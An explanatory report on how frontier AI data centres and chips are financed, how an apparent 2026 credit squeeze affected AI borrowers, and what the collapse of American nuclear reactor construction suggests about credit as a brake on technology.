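# Tight credit and financial regulation as ways of slowing frontier AI

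## How frontier AI is paid for, and how lenders could slow it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time and the work of building their successors. A handful of developers do most of that work, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. They make AI more capable mainly by scaling, which means using more computing power. This takes more specialised chips, more data centres (the buildings that house, power and cool the chips) and more money. Through 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of this out of their own earnings, but they have since turned to lenders. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported the central bank's finding that the sector now issues more debt in a year than most governments borrow.

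Could more expensive or scarcer credit cause a finance-driven slowdown in frontier AI, meaning one that nobody chose as a safety measure? And could governments, lenders or investors slow frontier AI deliberately, and should they? They would use financial measures, which are rules or conditions on lending, investing or disclosure meant to slow or shape AI development. One candidate is a higher capital requirement, the minimum share of its risk-adjusted lending that a bank must fund with its owners' money rather than borrowed money. Others are a duty to publish AI debts, safety questions that lenders ask before lending, and the methods climate campaigners use to try to move money out of fossil fuels. Financial regulators already use macroprudential policy, which is regulation meant to protect the financial system as a whole rather than individual banks. This could slow AI, though that isn't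 its purpose.

### Earnings, shares and debt

The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, very large cloud-computing companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending (money for long-lived things such as buildings and chips) was about $380 billion in 2025 and should roughly double in 2026, according to Stefan Hepp's Chicago Booth article *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* At that rate, it will soon exceed the cash their operations bring in.

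A company that runs short of earnings can sell new shares. Shareholders have no right to repayment, which suits a risky venture, but every new share dilutes the existing owners' stake. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank for central banks), adds that AI share prices swing widely and that companies can sell stock only during brief periods. Private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums this way, but far less than the cost of construction, which Insurance Journal (2026) put at more than $3 trillion. A letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites estimates that AI companies will have spent $1.4 trillion of their own money on data centres by 2028 and will need another $1.6 trillion from outside.

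Most of that outside money is debt. The simplest form is the bond, a tradable promise to pay interest and repay the sum borrowed on a set date. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone buying it at today's price. Its spread is the extra yield over a safe government bond, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Bonds that rating agencies consider safer are called investment grade, and riskier ones are known as junk. Hyperscalers issued about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Hepp. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* cites a Goldman Sachs count of $296 billion issued in 2026 by early November.

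Banks lend for construction and for particular projects, but they limit how much they lend to any one industry. Private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets, has grown alongside them. These lenders negotiate directly with the borrower and usually keep the loan until it falls due, so they can fit the terms to a half-built site that still lacks a power connection. Borrowers pay more for this flexibility, typically 150 to 200 basis points over a bank's construction loan, according to the law firm White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. Both kinds of lender write covenants into the contract, which are conditions that give the lender rights, such as demanding repayment, if the borrower breaches them.

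Hepp estimates the size of each channel as follows.

| Form of debt | What stands behind it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | The income of the whole company | About $520 billion |
| Project and data-centre loans | One site and the rent from its tenant | About $250 billion |
| Private credit | Varies from deal to deal | About $200 billion (a rough estimate) |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | Rents and similar income, pooled and sold to investors as bonds | About $60 billion |
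| Loans to specialist computing companies | Chips and other equipment that the lender can seize | About $35 billion |

In the second quarter of 2026, seven large technology companies had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets, the statements of what a company owns and owes. On top of that debt, their guarantees and contract commitments exceeded $2 trillion, and leases that had not yet started added almost $1 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve figures in Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, notes that these commitments have grown faster than the debt.

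### From the lender to the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from hyperscalers and from neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. These companies may rent their buildings from landlords who borrowed to build them. The interest a pension fund earns on a data-centre loan therefore comes, through several contracts, from what people and businesses pay for AI.

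Landlords are often special-purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to borrow for one project. Meta and Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, jointly own one for Meta's Hyperion data centre. According to the Senate Banking Committee letter, the vehicle raised nearly $30 billion, mostly as debt, which the investment company PIMCO packages into securities that investors trade. When the data centre is complete, Meta leases it, and the rent repays the investors. The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because a long commitment to pay rent is economically close to a debt.

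Lenders are more willing to lend to a weaker borrower if there is a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to pay if the borrower or tenant does not. OpenAI has agreed to pay CoreWeave $22 billion for computing capacity. In September 2025, Nvidia, which designs CoreWeave's chips and owns part of the company, signed a $6.3 billion deal to buy any capacity CoreWeave fails to sell until early 2032. CoreWeave can spend Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips. Critics call this circular financing, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that it makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge.

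In a newer example, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a vehicle in June 2026 to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle would sell the chips, and Broadcom, which manufactures them, would make up any shortfall. The senior lenders, who have first claim on the money, therefore charged little more than they would charge Broadcom. Hepp points out that Broadcom's own credit depends on selling AI chips, so a slump bad enough to trigger its promise would also damage Broadcom. This kind of backing can speed up AI development, because a developer can borrow on a stronger company's credit for as long as that company is willing to back the debt. It can also slow development, because the developer may lose the money through no fault of its own when the stronger company's credit weakens.

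### Dearer money and no money

Lenders can slow construction by charging more for credit or by refusing to lend, and the two have very different effects on a construction site. Both were happening at the end of October 2026, when some loans carried double-digit yields and funds were turning other deals away, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*.

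A budget of $45 billion buys a site with roughly one gigawatt of servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or nearer $30 billion if the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and other overheads. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn put the cost at up to $47 billion for sites with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Estimates vary widely. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites $35 billion from analysts at Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

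Suppose the owner borrows the whole $45 billion and repays it in equal yearly sums. Each payment is

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the loan, r the interest rate and n the number of years. Over ten years the payment is about $6.4 billion a year at 7% and $7.3 billion at 10%, or 14% more. An owner who could spend only $6.4 billion a year would have to build a site costing $39.4 billion, an eighth smaller. That is a real cost but a weak brake. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at that speed five weeks of growth make up an eighth.

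The life of the chips can matter more than the interest rate. Epoch AI has a separate model of a one-gigawatt site that costs about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity and staff. The annual cost rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A lender who expects a short life will want the money back sooner, which can make a project much more expensive each year without a higher interest rate. Repaying the $45 billion loan over five years, for example, costs $11 billion a year even at 7%.

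A high enough interest rate can stop a project as effectively as a refusal to lend. A site expected to earn $7 billion a year after running costs can meet its payments at 7% over ten years but not at 10%, so it isn't worth building at the higher rate. Lenders also refuse some loans at any rate. A very high rate makes default more likely, and a bank that has reached its limit for one industry will not exceed it for an extra percentage point. Other lenders cannot value the collateral, the property they would seize after a default. Michael Arougheti, who runs the asset manager Ares, said his firm would stay out of chip loans because he did not know how to judge how quickly the technology loses value, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026).

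A lender's refusal stops a site altogether if no other lender steps in and the owner cannot pay in cash. Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025) reports that Oracle's main data-centre backer declined in December 2025 to finance a one-gigawatt site in Michigan. A borrower in that position first looks for funding elsewhere, and hyperscalers have more options than neoclouds do. Refusal can also affect finished sites, because an owner whose loan falls due before the chips have paid for themselves needs a new loan. If no lender provides one, the existing lenders may take the chips and sell them to someone else, who will keep using them.

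### Why building and research can part ways

Developers use the same kinds of chip for research, which includes running experiments and training models, and for inference, which means answering customers' requests. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found from the accounts of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai that the final training run, which produces the finished model, takes only a minority of the research computing budget.

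A developer that got no new chips could therefore still speed up its research. Raising the share of its computing power used for research from a half to three quarters would increase research computing by 50%. But it would lose sales, which it needs to pay the rent on its chips, so a developer short of credit might well do the reverse and cut research to keep its customers. A developer could also get chips by outbidding other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves OpenAI and Anthropic room to do this for a few years.

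AI research could slow without slowing data-centre construction. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. The bond-market publication GlobalCapital responded with *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe*, which argues that Amodei wanted to restrain the development of dangerous systems, not sales of AI, and that even if all research stopped at once, businesses and the public would keep adopting the technology. Companies would therefore still have to borrow for chips, data centres and power. The article cites a forecast by the research firm CreditSights that hyperscalers would spend $825 billion in 2026 and substantially more in 2027.

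This argument is persuasive about the long run but overstated about the short run. If OpenAI had stopped all research at the end of 2025, it could have moved about half of its chips to serving customers, enough to double its service without a new loan. At its recent growth rate, that is about six months' worth of building. The argument also assumes that demand will keep rising for models that have stopped improving, and GlobalCapital itself doubts that customers will pay much once cheaper products are good enough.

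Less borrowing would probably leave research unaffected only for a while. A developer can move chips from serving customers to research, but it can't move the same chips twice, and it can outbid other users only until it has most of the chips. After that, more computing power for research requires new chips, which somebody has to finance. A credit squeeze of a few months might not affect research. One that lasted for years would be hard to escape, although better chips and more efficient training methods would soften its effect.

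Even then, the result need not be a pause. In a pause, developers temporarily stop training models more capable than existing ones. With slower growth, they continue, but their computing power rises less quickly than before. If tight credit cut a developer's growth in computing power from fourfold to twofold a year, a sixteenfold increase would take four years instead of two, and research would continue throughout. Epoch AI similarly argues that the world's stock of AI chips could grow for years even if capital spending stayed flat, and that companies could train new models even on a fixed stock. A cancelled data centre or a fall in capital spending is therefore at most a sign of slower growth, and evidence of a pause would have to come from developers' training runs.

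## The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Between July and December 2026, credit became more expensive for AI builders and, for some, harder to get. Neoclouds and the owners of unfinished data centres faced most of the increase, while the largest technology companies kept borrowing at spreads only slightly higher than before. The episode is a direct test of whether tight credit can slow frontier AI, but by early December it had lasted only a few months.

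### From Treasury yields to junk bonds

When yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) rise, other borrowers' costs tend to rise too. Yields began rising before the autumn. On 29 July the yield on 30-year Treasuries passed 5.2%, a 19-year high, according to Saphir's *Fed chief Warsh faces hard choice on inflation*. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had just left its short-term rate at 3.50–3.75%. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, had promised to bring inflation down but had not signalled that he would raise rates. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) had already reported that Wall Street was less eager to buy AI debt.

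The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 16 September. At the press conference, Warsh attributed the rise in bond yields to a strong economy, conflicts abroad and heavy capital spending. He said hyperscalers were raising money in the market and that "the competition for capital is real" (Business Times, *Fed's Warsh lays out forces driving up bond yields*, 2026). Warsh was describing AI companies as one cause of high borrowing costs, but those costs could also slow AI companies. Money that investors put into a hyperscaler's bonds is no longer available to a neocloud, which then has to offer a higher yield.

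The strain showed early in the market for junk bonds. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that was developing a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, so it must repay about $35 million more than it received. It also had to pay 7.875% annual interest and promise to repay the principal in instalments. A tenant as strong as Meta would normally have reassured investors, but they wanted extra compensation for the risk that CleanSpark would finish late. Investors had bought all four junk-rated data-centre bonds since July at a discount, compared with three of ten in the year before, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, which draws on reporting by the technology publication The Information.

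A dispute over a much larger site made that risk more concrete. In late September Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl company developing a data centre in New Mexico. Force majeure clauses excuse or postpone a party's obligations when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting them. Oracle cited a delay in the power supply and wanted to defer its payments if the site opened late. Banks had arranged $18 billion of loans for the project. People familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would owe the rent even if the site never received power, so the lenders may have been safe all along. But one banker expected the notice to make some banks demand stricter terms or reconsider such loans. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi's bank, which had all helped to arrange landmark AI financings, were already more cautious about data-centre projects.

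No major deal had collapsed at that point. Connor Minnaar, a bond manager at Manulife, told The Information that many companies were making concessions because they were racing to bring capacity online and considered the cost of borrowing secondary.

### October and November

CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week in mid-October, and the yield on one of its unsecured bonds, which are not backed by specific assets, rose above 15%. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, summarises the newspaper coverage of that week. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out their computing capacity on shorter contracts, so it could still owe rent after its customers leave. Bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would fail to meet its obligations. Its chief executive called the market moves irrational, and the shares recovered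 somewhat after Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, defended the company.

These figures come from trading in existing bonds, and traders can be wrong. Bloomberg's report of 28 October is better evidence about new loans. Its reporters spoke to more than 30 people involved in financing data centres, all of whom said raising money had become significantly harder within months. One hedge fund had rejected a deal because the customer could leave if construction ran more than three months late. A large European bank was near its limit on lending to the sector and could need five months to sell old loans to make room for new ones. Insurers that take on part of banks' risk were also near their limits.

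Yields on the highest-rated bonds backed by data-centre rents rose from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% by October. Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, thought issuing these bonds would become much harder as the cost approached 8%, because many data-centre owners have signed long leases at fixed rents and cannot pass the increase on to tenants. The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta against default reached record highs. The trading firm Citadel Securities had cautioned clients that even the biggest technology companies could run into trouble, but it was not predicting an imminent credit crunch, and technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars that same week.

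In early November the Nasdaq 100, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell into a correction, meaning a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. On 9 November Reuters reported that lenders were pulling back from AI. Some were trying to sell existing loans. The Dutch bank ING was looking for buyers for $500 million of data-centre loans, including $25 million connected with Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. According to Infobae, sellers were offering loan portfolios at steep discounts, and loans for chips fared worst because investors feared the chips would lose their value before the borrowers had repaid.

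### Who pays more

Reuters used data from LSEG, a financial-data company, to measure how much spreads had widened over three months on 110 AI-related bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033. CNA published the analysis on 2 December. The wider spreads came on top of the general rise in Treasury yields.

| Borrower | Median increase in spread over three months |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points |
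| All the hyperscalers | 18 basis points |
| Chipmakers | 30 basis points |
| Data-centre projects | 118 basis points |
| Oracle | 178 basis points |
| CoreWeave (four unsecured bonds) | 557 basis points |

On a new $10 billion bond, the increase would cost a company like Microsoft about $15 million a year and Oracle about $178 million. Oracle's increase is larger because it has far more debt relative to the cash it generates than the other hyperscalers do. A data centre's tenant also affects how much spreads rise. They rose by 61 basis points for Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon, and by 290 for the bonds that financed Galaxy's Helios campus, which is leased to CoreWeave.

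The narrow range of maturities keeps very long or very short bonds from distorting the comparison. But a median gives a small bond the same weight as a large one, and the analysis leaves out private credit and bank loans, which fund much of the construction. It also measures the rate investors would demand on existing debt, which borrowers don't pay until they borrow again.

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5% by early December, a ruinous rate for a company that has to keep buying chips. In November it had said that it planned to avoid more unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027. Its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, was expected to cost only 7–7.5% and to cover more than 90% of the spending it was meant for. Lenders were still willing to finance CoreWeave's chips as long as they could seize them if it defaulted. The company would have to find the rest of the money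 itself, up to $1 billion for every $10 billion of equipment, and the squeeze had closed off unsecured borrowing, one of the usual sources.

### The SpaceX chip deal

The biggest financing of the autumn was for SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. On 22 October, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported that the deal was becoming more expensive. Four days later, SpaceX announced that it had a binding commitment. The deal's arrangers, Apollo and Goldman Sachs, set the final price in the third week of November and called the deal the largest financing of AI chips to date.

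The deal works much like Anthropic's arrangement with Apollo and Blackstone. A special-purpose vehicle named Saturn Funding Trust borrows the money, buys Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and leases them to SpaceX for about five years. SpaceX must pay even if the equipment fails or a natural disaster strikes, according to El Balad's *أيلون ماسك يقترض 40 مليار دولار لشراء رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. That term prevents SpaceX from making the kind of claim Oracle made in New Mexico.

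Világgazdaság's *A SpaceX 44 milliárd dolláros chipügylete mintát adhat az egész AI-iparnak* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lenders promised money in stages, as the equipment became available, and had little scope to trade their debt early on. SpaceX's investors paid in full at the start. Their money sits in a separate account, where it can earn interest on Treasuries until the chips arrive in the first half of 2027. Large investors could trade the bonds from the first day, which suited bond funds that like to be able to sell quickly.

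News reports give the deal's size as $32 billion, $40 billion or $44 billion, because they count different things:

- **$40 billion** is roughly what SpaceX expects to pay in principal over the life of the leases. The figure comes from its October filing, which Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo* describes.
- **$44 billion** is the total that Apollo and Goldman Sachs said they had raised in notes, a form of bond, after enlarging the sale to meet demand. CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* reports their statement. The enlargement came after SpaceX's filing and probably explains most of the gap between the two figures.
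- **$32 billion** is the sum of three classes of bonds whose yields became public. TechRadar's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* lists $25.17 billion at 8.259%, $4.4 billion at 7.66% and $2.564 billion at 8.36%, which comes to $32.1 billion.

That leaves about $12 billion. Bloomberg reports that the package included bank loans, whereas Apollo and Goldman Sachs describe the whole $44 billion as notes. This difference doesn't change the total.

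The arrangers say investors ordered more bonds than were on offer. But investors had already committed to about $26 billion of the $32 billion in bonds, so only about $6 billion went to the wider market that week. The sale shows that a few very large investors, including BlackRock, would finance AI chips for a high enough return. It is weaker evidence of how much ordinary bond funds would buy.

SpaceX paid a high interest rate for an investment-grade borrower. The largest class of its bonds yielded 8.259%, when the average for highly rated American bonds was 5.95%. The bonds sold to corporate-bond investors also yielded about 100 basis points more than SpaceX's own bonds from earlier in the year, which amounts to about $250 million a year in extra interest on the largest class. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, claims that the company's AI infrastructure pays for itself in less than a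 year. If he is right, the extra interest would hardly affect the decision to build.

Musk attributed the deal to SpaceX's credit rating and its income from rockets and satellite internet, and warned that neoclouds without such income were struggling to raise money. SpaceX also sells computing capacity to cloud customers, so he was talking about his competitors, but the spreads on CoreWeave's bonds support his warning.

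### How much borrowing continued

Totals for AI borrowing differ widely, mostly because they cover different borrowers or periods. The figure for 2025 comes from Roytburg (2026), *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg | Hyperscalers' bonds | 2025 | $121 billion |
| CNA | Hyperscalers' bonds | 2026 to early December | $279 billion |
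| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers' bonds | 2026 to early November | $296 billion |
| Fortune | Bonds of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | January 2025 to mid-July 2026 | More than $300 billion |
| 董 | AI-related junk bonds | 2026 to about the end of September | About $55 billion |
| Bloomberg | Data-centre securities backed by rents or mortgages | 2026 to late October | About $22 billion |
| CNA | AI-related debt in general | 2026 to early December | More than $500 billion |

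Goldman Sachs and LSEG both count hyperscaler bonds, but Goldman's total for early November is higher than LSEG's total a month later, so they must define hyperscalers or their bonds differently. Subtracting one count from another would therefore give a meaningless result. Even so, hyperscalers clearly sold more than twice as many bonds in 2026 as in 2025.

AI debt issuance fell sharply in the middle of the year, which the annual totals don't show. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June and only $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%. But June was unusual because Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale in five years, and SpaceX sold another $25 billion just after listing its shares. If June's total includes both deals, the rest of the market still fell steeply, from $63 billion to $23 billion, or by nearly two thirds. SpaceX's November deal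 alone was then almost twice the size of September's total. Monthly totals are a poor guide to whether lenders have stopped lending, because one borrower can change them this much.

### Interest rates, markets and the boom

Whether the squeeze could end the boom depends partly on who is causing it. In a column that Mint reprinted as *Yes, the Fed can kill the AI boom*, Greg Ip, the Wall Street Journal's chief economics commentator, argues that the Fed has the power to end it. He was answering investors such as Bill Ackman, who had asked whether the race for superintelligence offers returns so large that interest rates no longer matter.

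Ip thinks this objection is wrong about how interest rates work. A higher rate adds to an AI company's interest bill, but it also makes short-term borrowing more expensive throughout the financial system, including for investors who buy risky assets with borrowed money. As their funding tightens, they stop buying new share offerings, junk bonds and private loans, and companies that rely on selling them can no longer build. He points to the crashes of 1929 and 1987 and the collapse of internet shares after 2000 as cases where the Fed raised rates first. He thinks the Fed doesn't want to end the AI boom but would accept doing so if it had no other way to bring inflation down to 2%.

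Markets can also tighten credit before the Fed acts. The Business Times' *AI mania can't survive higher interest rates* argues that the price of money deflates bubbles, and that companies now have to compete for money with heavily indebted governments. The order of events in 2026 gives some support to the idea that markets can move first. Long-term Treasury yields reached their 19-year high while the Fed was holding its rate steady, and the run of discounted junk bonds began in July, two months before the Fed moved. Investors may have been anticipating the September increase, in which case the Fed contributed indirectly. But a quarter-point increase cannot by itself explain a rise of more than five percentage points in CoreWeave's spreads. Most of that rise must reflect how investors had come to see the company.

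Others doubt that interest rates matter much to AI. Andrew Sheets of Morgan Stanley says a company expecting a double-digit return will not change its plans because its borrowing costs rise from 5.5% to 6%. Permits, land and power more often hold builders up, according to 聯合新聞網's *企業AI投資不怕升息 聯準會抗通膨恐讓非科技業更痛*, which relays reporting by the New York Times. On this view, higher rates would mainly hurt people buying homes and cars.

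Sheets's reasoning applies well to Alphabet or Microsoft but poorly to a neocloud such as Volta Infrastructure, which had to pay more than 11% interest on a $5 billion loan in October. At that rate, a project that returns 12% has almost no margin, and a small delay would turn it into a loss. A rise in Treasury yields that is a minor problem for Microsoft can therefore put a neocloud out of business.

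Warsh took a middle position after the Fed left its rate unchanged on 28 October. He said he had never believed that AI was immune to monetary policy, because "Interest rates get in the cracks", and cited the jump in borrowing costs for some riskier companies as evidence. Mark Cabana of Bank of America replied that the recent wobbles in risky assets "were not that big", as Hindustan Times' *The Fed's AI Puzzle* reports. Warsh's evidence shows that investors had become choosier, but only construction activity and spending plans could show whether anyone had built less.

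### Has building or training slowed?

Many data centres are running late, but credit is seldom the stated reason. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked for any reason in 2026, as of mid-October. More than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce moratoria or other restrictions on AI infrastructure during the year, and utility regulators refused grid connections to projects without their own power supply. Parekh, who reports these figures, also cites an estimate by Bernstein analysts that only about 35% of the data centres planned in the United States are credible, so a cancelled project may be one that was unlikely to be built anyway.

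Problems with electricity supply caused several of the best-documented delays, including the one at Oracle's site in New Mexico. The neocloud Nscale is planning a data centre at Loughton in England, but the grid is not expected to deliver power there until the 2030s, and Microsoft has reportedly withdrawn as the main customer. Edged Compute's opening in Chicago has slipped into 2028 because of delays in power transmission, which led the rating agency S&P to downgrade its bonds. Counting the Chicago site as one held up by tight credit would therefore reverse cause and effect.

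The evidence of an effect is stronger for share offerings. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by SoftBank, has put its offering on hold. It needs $174 billion to fulfil its contracts, most of them with OpenAI, and has not yet completed a data centre. Bloomberg reports that offerings by the AI infrastructure companies Nscale, Elice and Firmus have also run into difficulty. Anthropic, by contrast, has published a prospectus for its share sale.

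The squeeze could most plausibly reach frontier developers through these companies. If SB Energy cannot raise the money elsewhere, OpenAI will receive computing power late or have to find another supplier. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running out of nearly 500,000 planned, and Anthropic can leave its $45 billion contract with Nscale if a large site in West Virginia falls behind. Nebius has raised perhaps a fifth of the $250 billion it needs for its planned five gigawatts. These gaps suggest that future supply could fall short, but they don't establish that lenders have already stopped a particular site, because a company can have years of fundraising ahead of it even when credit is easy.

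The hyperscalers, the biggest spenders, had not visibly changed their plans. At the start of October, analysts still expected them to spend about $700 billion in 2026 and to stay near that level for several years. Neither Bloomberg's October report nor CNA's December analysis mentions a hyperscaler cutting its plans because of borrowing costs. Carlyle, a private-equity firm, had turned down several data-centre deals, but Bloomberg does not say whether another lender took them.

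Neither article documents an effect on frontier training, such as a training run or model release postponed for lack of money. The pauses in training that OpenAI announced in 2026 followed safety incidents. This is weak evidence that the squeeze had no effect, because both articles are about debt markets, and a developer that delayed a run to save money would have little reason to announce it while investors were looking for signs of weakness.

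It would also be early to see an effect on training. The chips that SpaceX financed in November will arrive in the first half of 2027, and a developer cannot train on them until they are installed and running. If lenders refused to finance a similar order in October 2026, the gap would appear only in 2027. On 21 November, the day after Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced the $44 billion deal, Musk wrote that the cash shortage would be "nuts next year", because companies would need hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the wait between receiving chips and earning money from them. He gave no workings for the estimate, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Handed SpaceX $44 Billion for AI Chips*, but companies do face that wait, because they owe rent on their chips from delivery and customers pay only once the chips work.

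## High interest rates and the end of American nuclear construction

The credit squeeze of 2026 is too recent to show whether tight credit can hold back a technology for decades. American nuclear power is the closest historical test. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in the next 25 years. Interest rates were extremely high for part of the slump, and reactors are unusually sensitive to them because they cost so much and take so long to build. But demand for electricity slowed in the same period, construction costs rose sharply, and an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 damaged public trust.

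### Orders and cancellations

American buyers had ordered 259 reactors by 2003 and cancelled 124 of them, according to the *Annual Energy Review 2003* from the Energy Information Administration, the US Department of Energy's statistical agency. The agency's yearly counts show that orders stopped abruptly.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Reactors licensed to operate at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
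| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 87 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 96 |

Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. The prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, did not peak until 1980–81, when it reached about 20%, so neither the accident nor that peak can have started the slump. Both are more plausible causes of the 42 reactor cancellations in 1980–82, the most in any three-year period.

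The number of working reactors kept rising for 12 years after the last order and peaked at 112 in 1990, because utilities were still finishing plants ordered in the early 1970s. Anyone who judged the industry by its output would have missed the collapse for more than a decade.

### Interest during construction

A utility pays for a reactor years before it can sell the reactor's electricity. Until the reactor opens, interest builds up on the money the utility has borrowed and on the unpaid interest. Accountants call the total "interest during construction."

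Suppose a utility spends money evenly over T years and pays an interest rate r, compounded continuously. A dollar it spends at time t grows to e^(r(T−t)) dollars of debt by the time the plant opens. Averaging this over the whole construction period gives the final cost of each dollar spent:

F = (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

| Interest rate | Six years to build | Twelve years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.17 | $1.37 |
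| 12% | $1.46 | $2.24 |

Starting from six years at 5%, the longer construction time alone adds 20 cents to each dollar of construction spending, and the higher rate alone adds 30 cents. Together they add $1.07, more than twice the sum of the separate effects, because each year of delay costs more when rates are high. Overruns also accrue interest, so every extra dollar of concrete or labour on a plant built over the longer period at the higher rate becomes $2.24.

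Real reactors have come close to the table's worst case. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, cites an estimate that interest made up 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that financing nearly doubled the cost of two recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

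Utilities were also short of cash. State commissions set their electricity prices, and many did not let them charge customers for a plant until it was running. In the meantime, a utility could record an "allowance for funds used during construction" as income, although this brought in no cash. The Congressional Research Service (1984) compared this to a company holding much of its assets in long-overdue bills. Rating agencies viewed such earnings unfavorably, and a lower rating made the next loan more expensive.

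Also, covenants in utilities' existing bonds typically restricted new borrowing unless earnings covered interest by a set margin, and by the early 1980s many utilities had little margin left. They could still sell shares, but most utility shares traded below book value, so each sale diluted the existing owners. Private utilities had relied on outside investors for only 30% of their new capital in the early 1960s, but for more than half by about 1980.

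### The Washington default

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of publicly owned utilities, set out to build five reactors in the 1970s. It began borrowing for one plant in 1971 and started construction on four more in 1975, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. The consortium expected rapid growth in demand. In 1976 the head of the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, warned utilities that by mid-1983 it might not be able to meet their needs.

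The consortium issued $2.25 billion of bonds for plants 4 and 5 on behalf of 88 utilities (Martorelli 2022). Costs ran far over budget. In July 1981 *WPPSS* (1981), an analysis for bond investors, called the consortium's ability to raise more money for the two plants "highly questionable" unless the utilities made firmer commitments. The consortium cancelled plants 4 and 5 in 1982 and halted work on plants 1 and 3. Plant 1 was 60% complete and had cost $2.1 billion. Plant 2 was the only one to open, in 1984.

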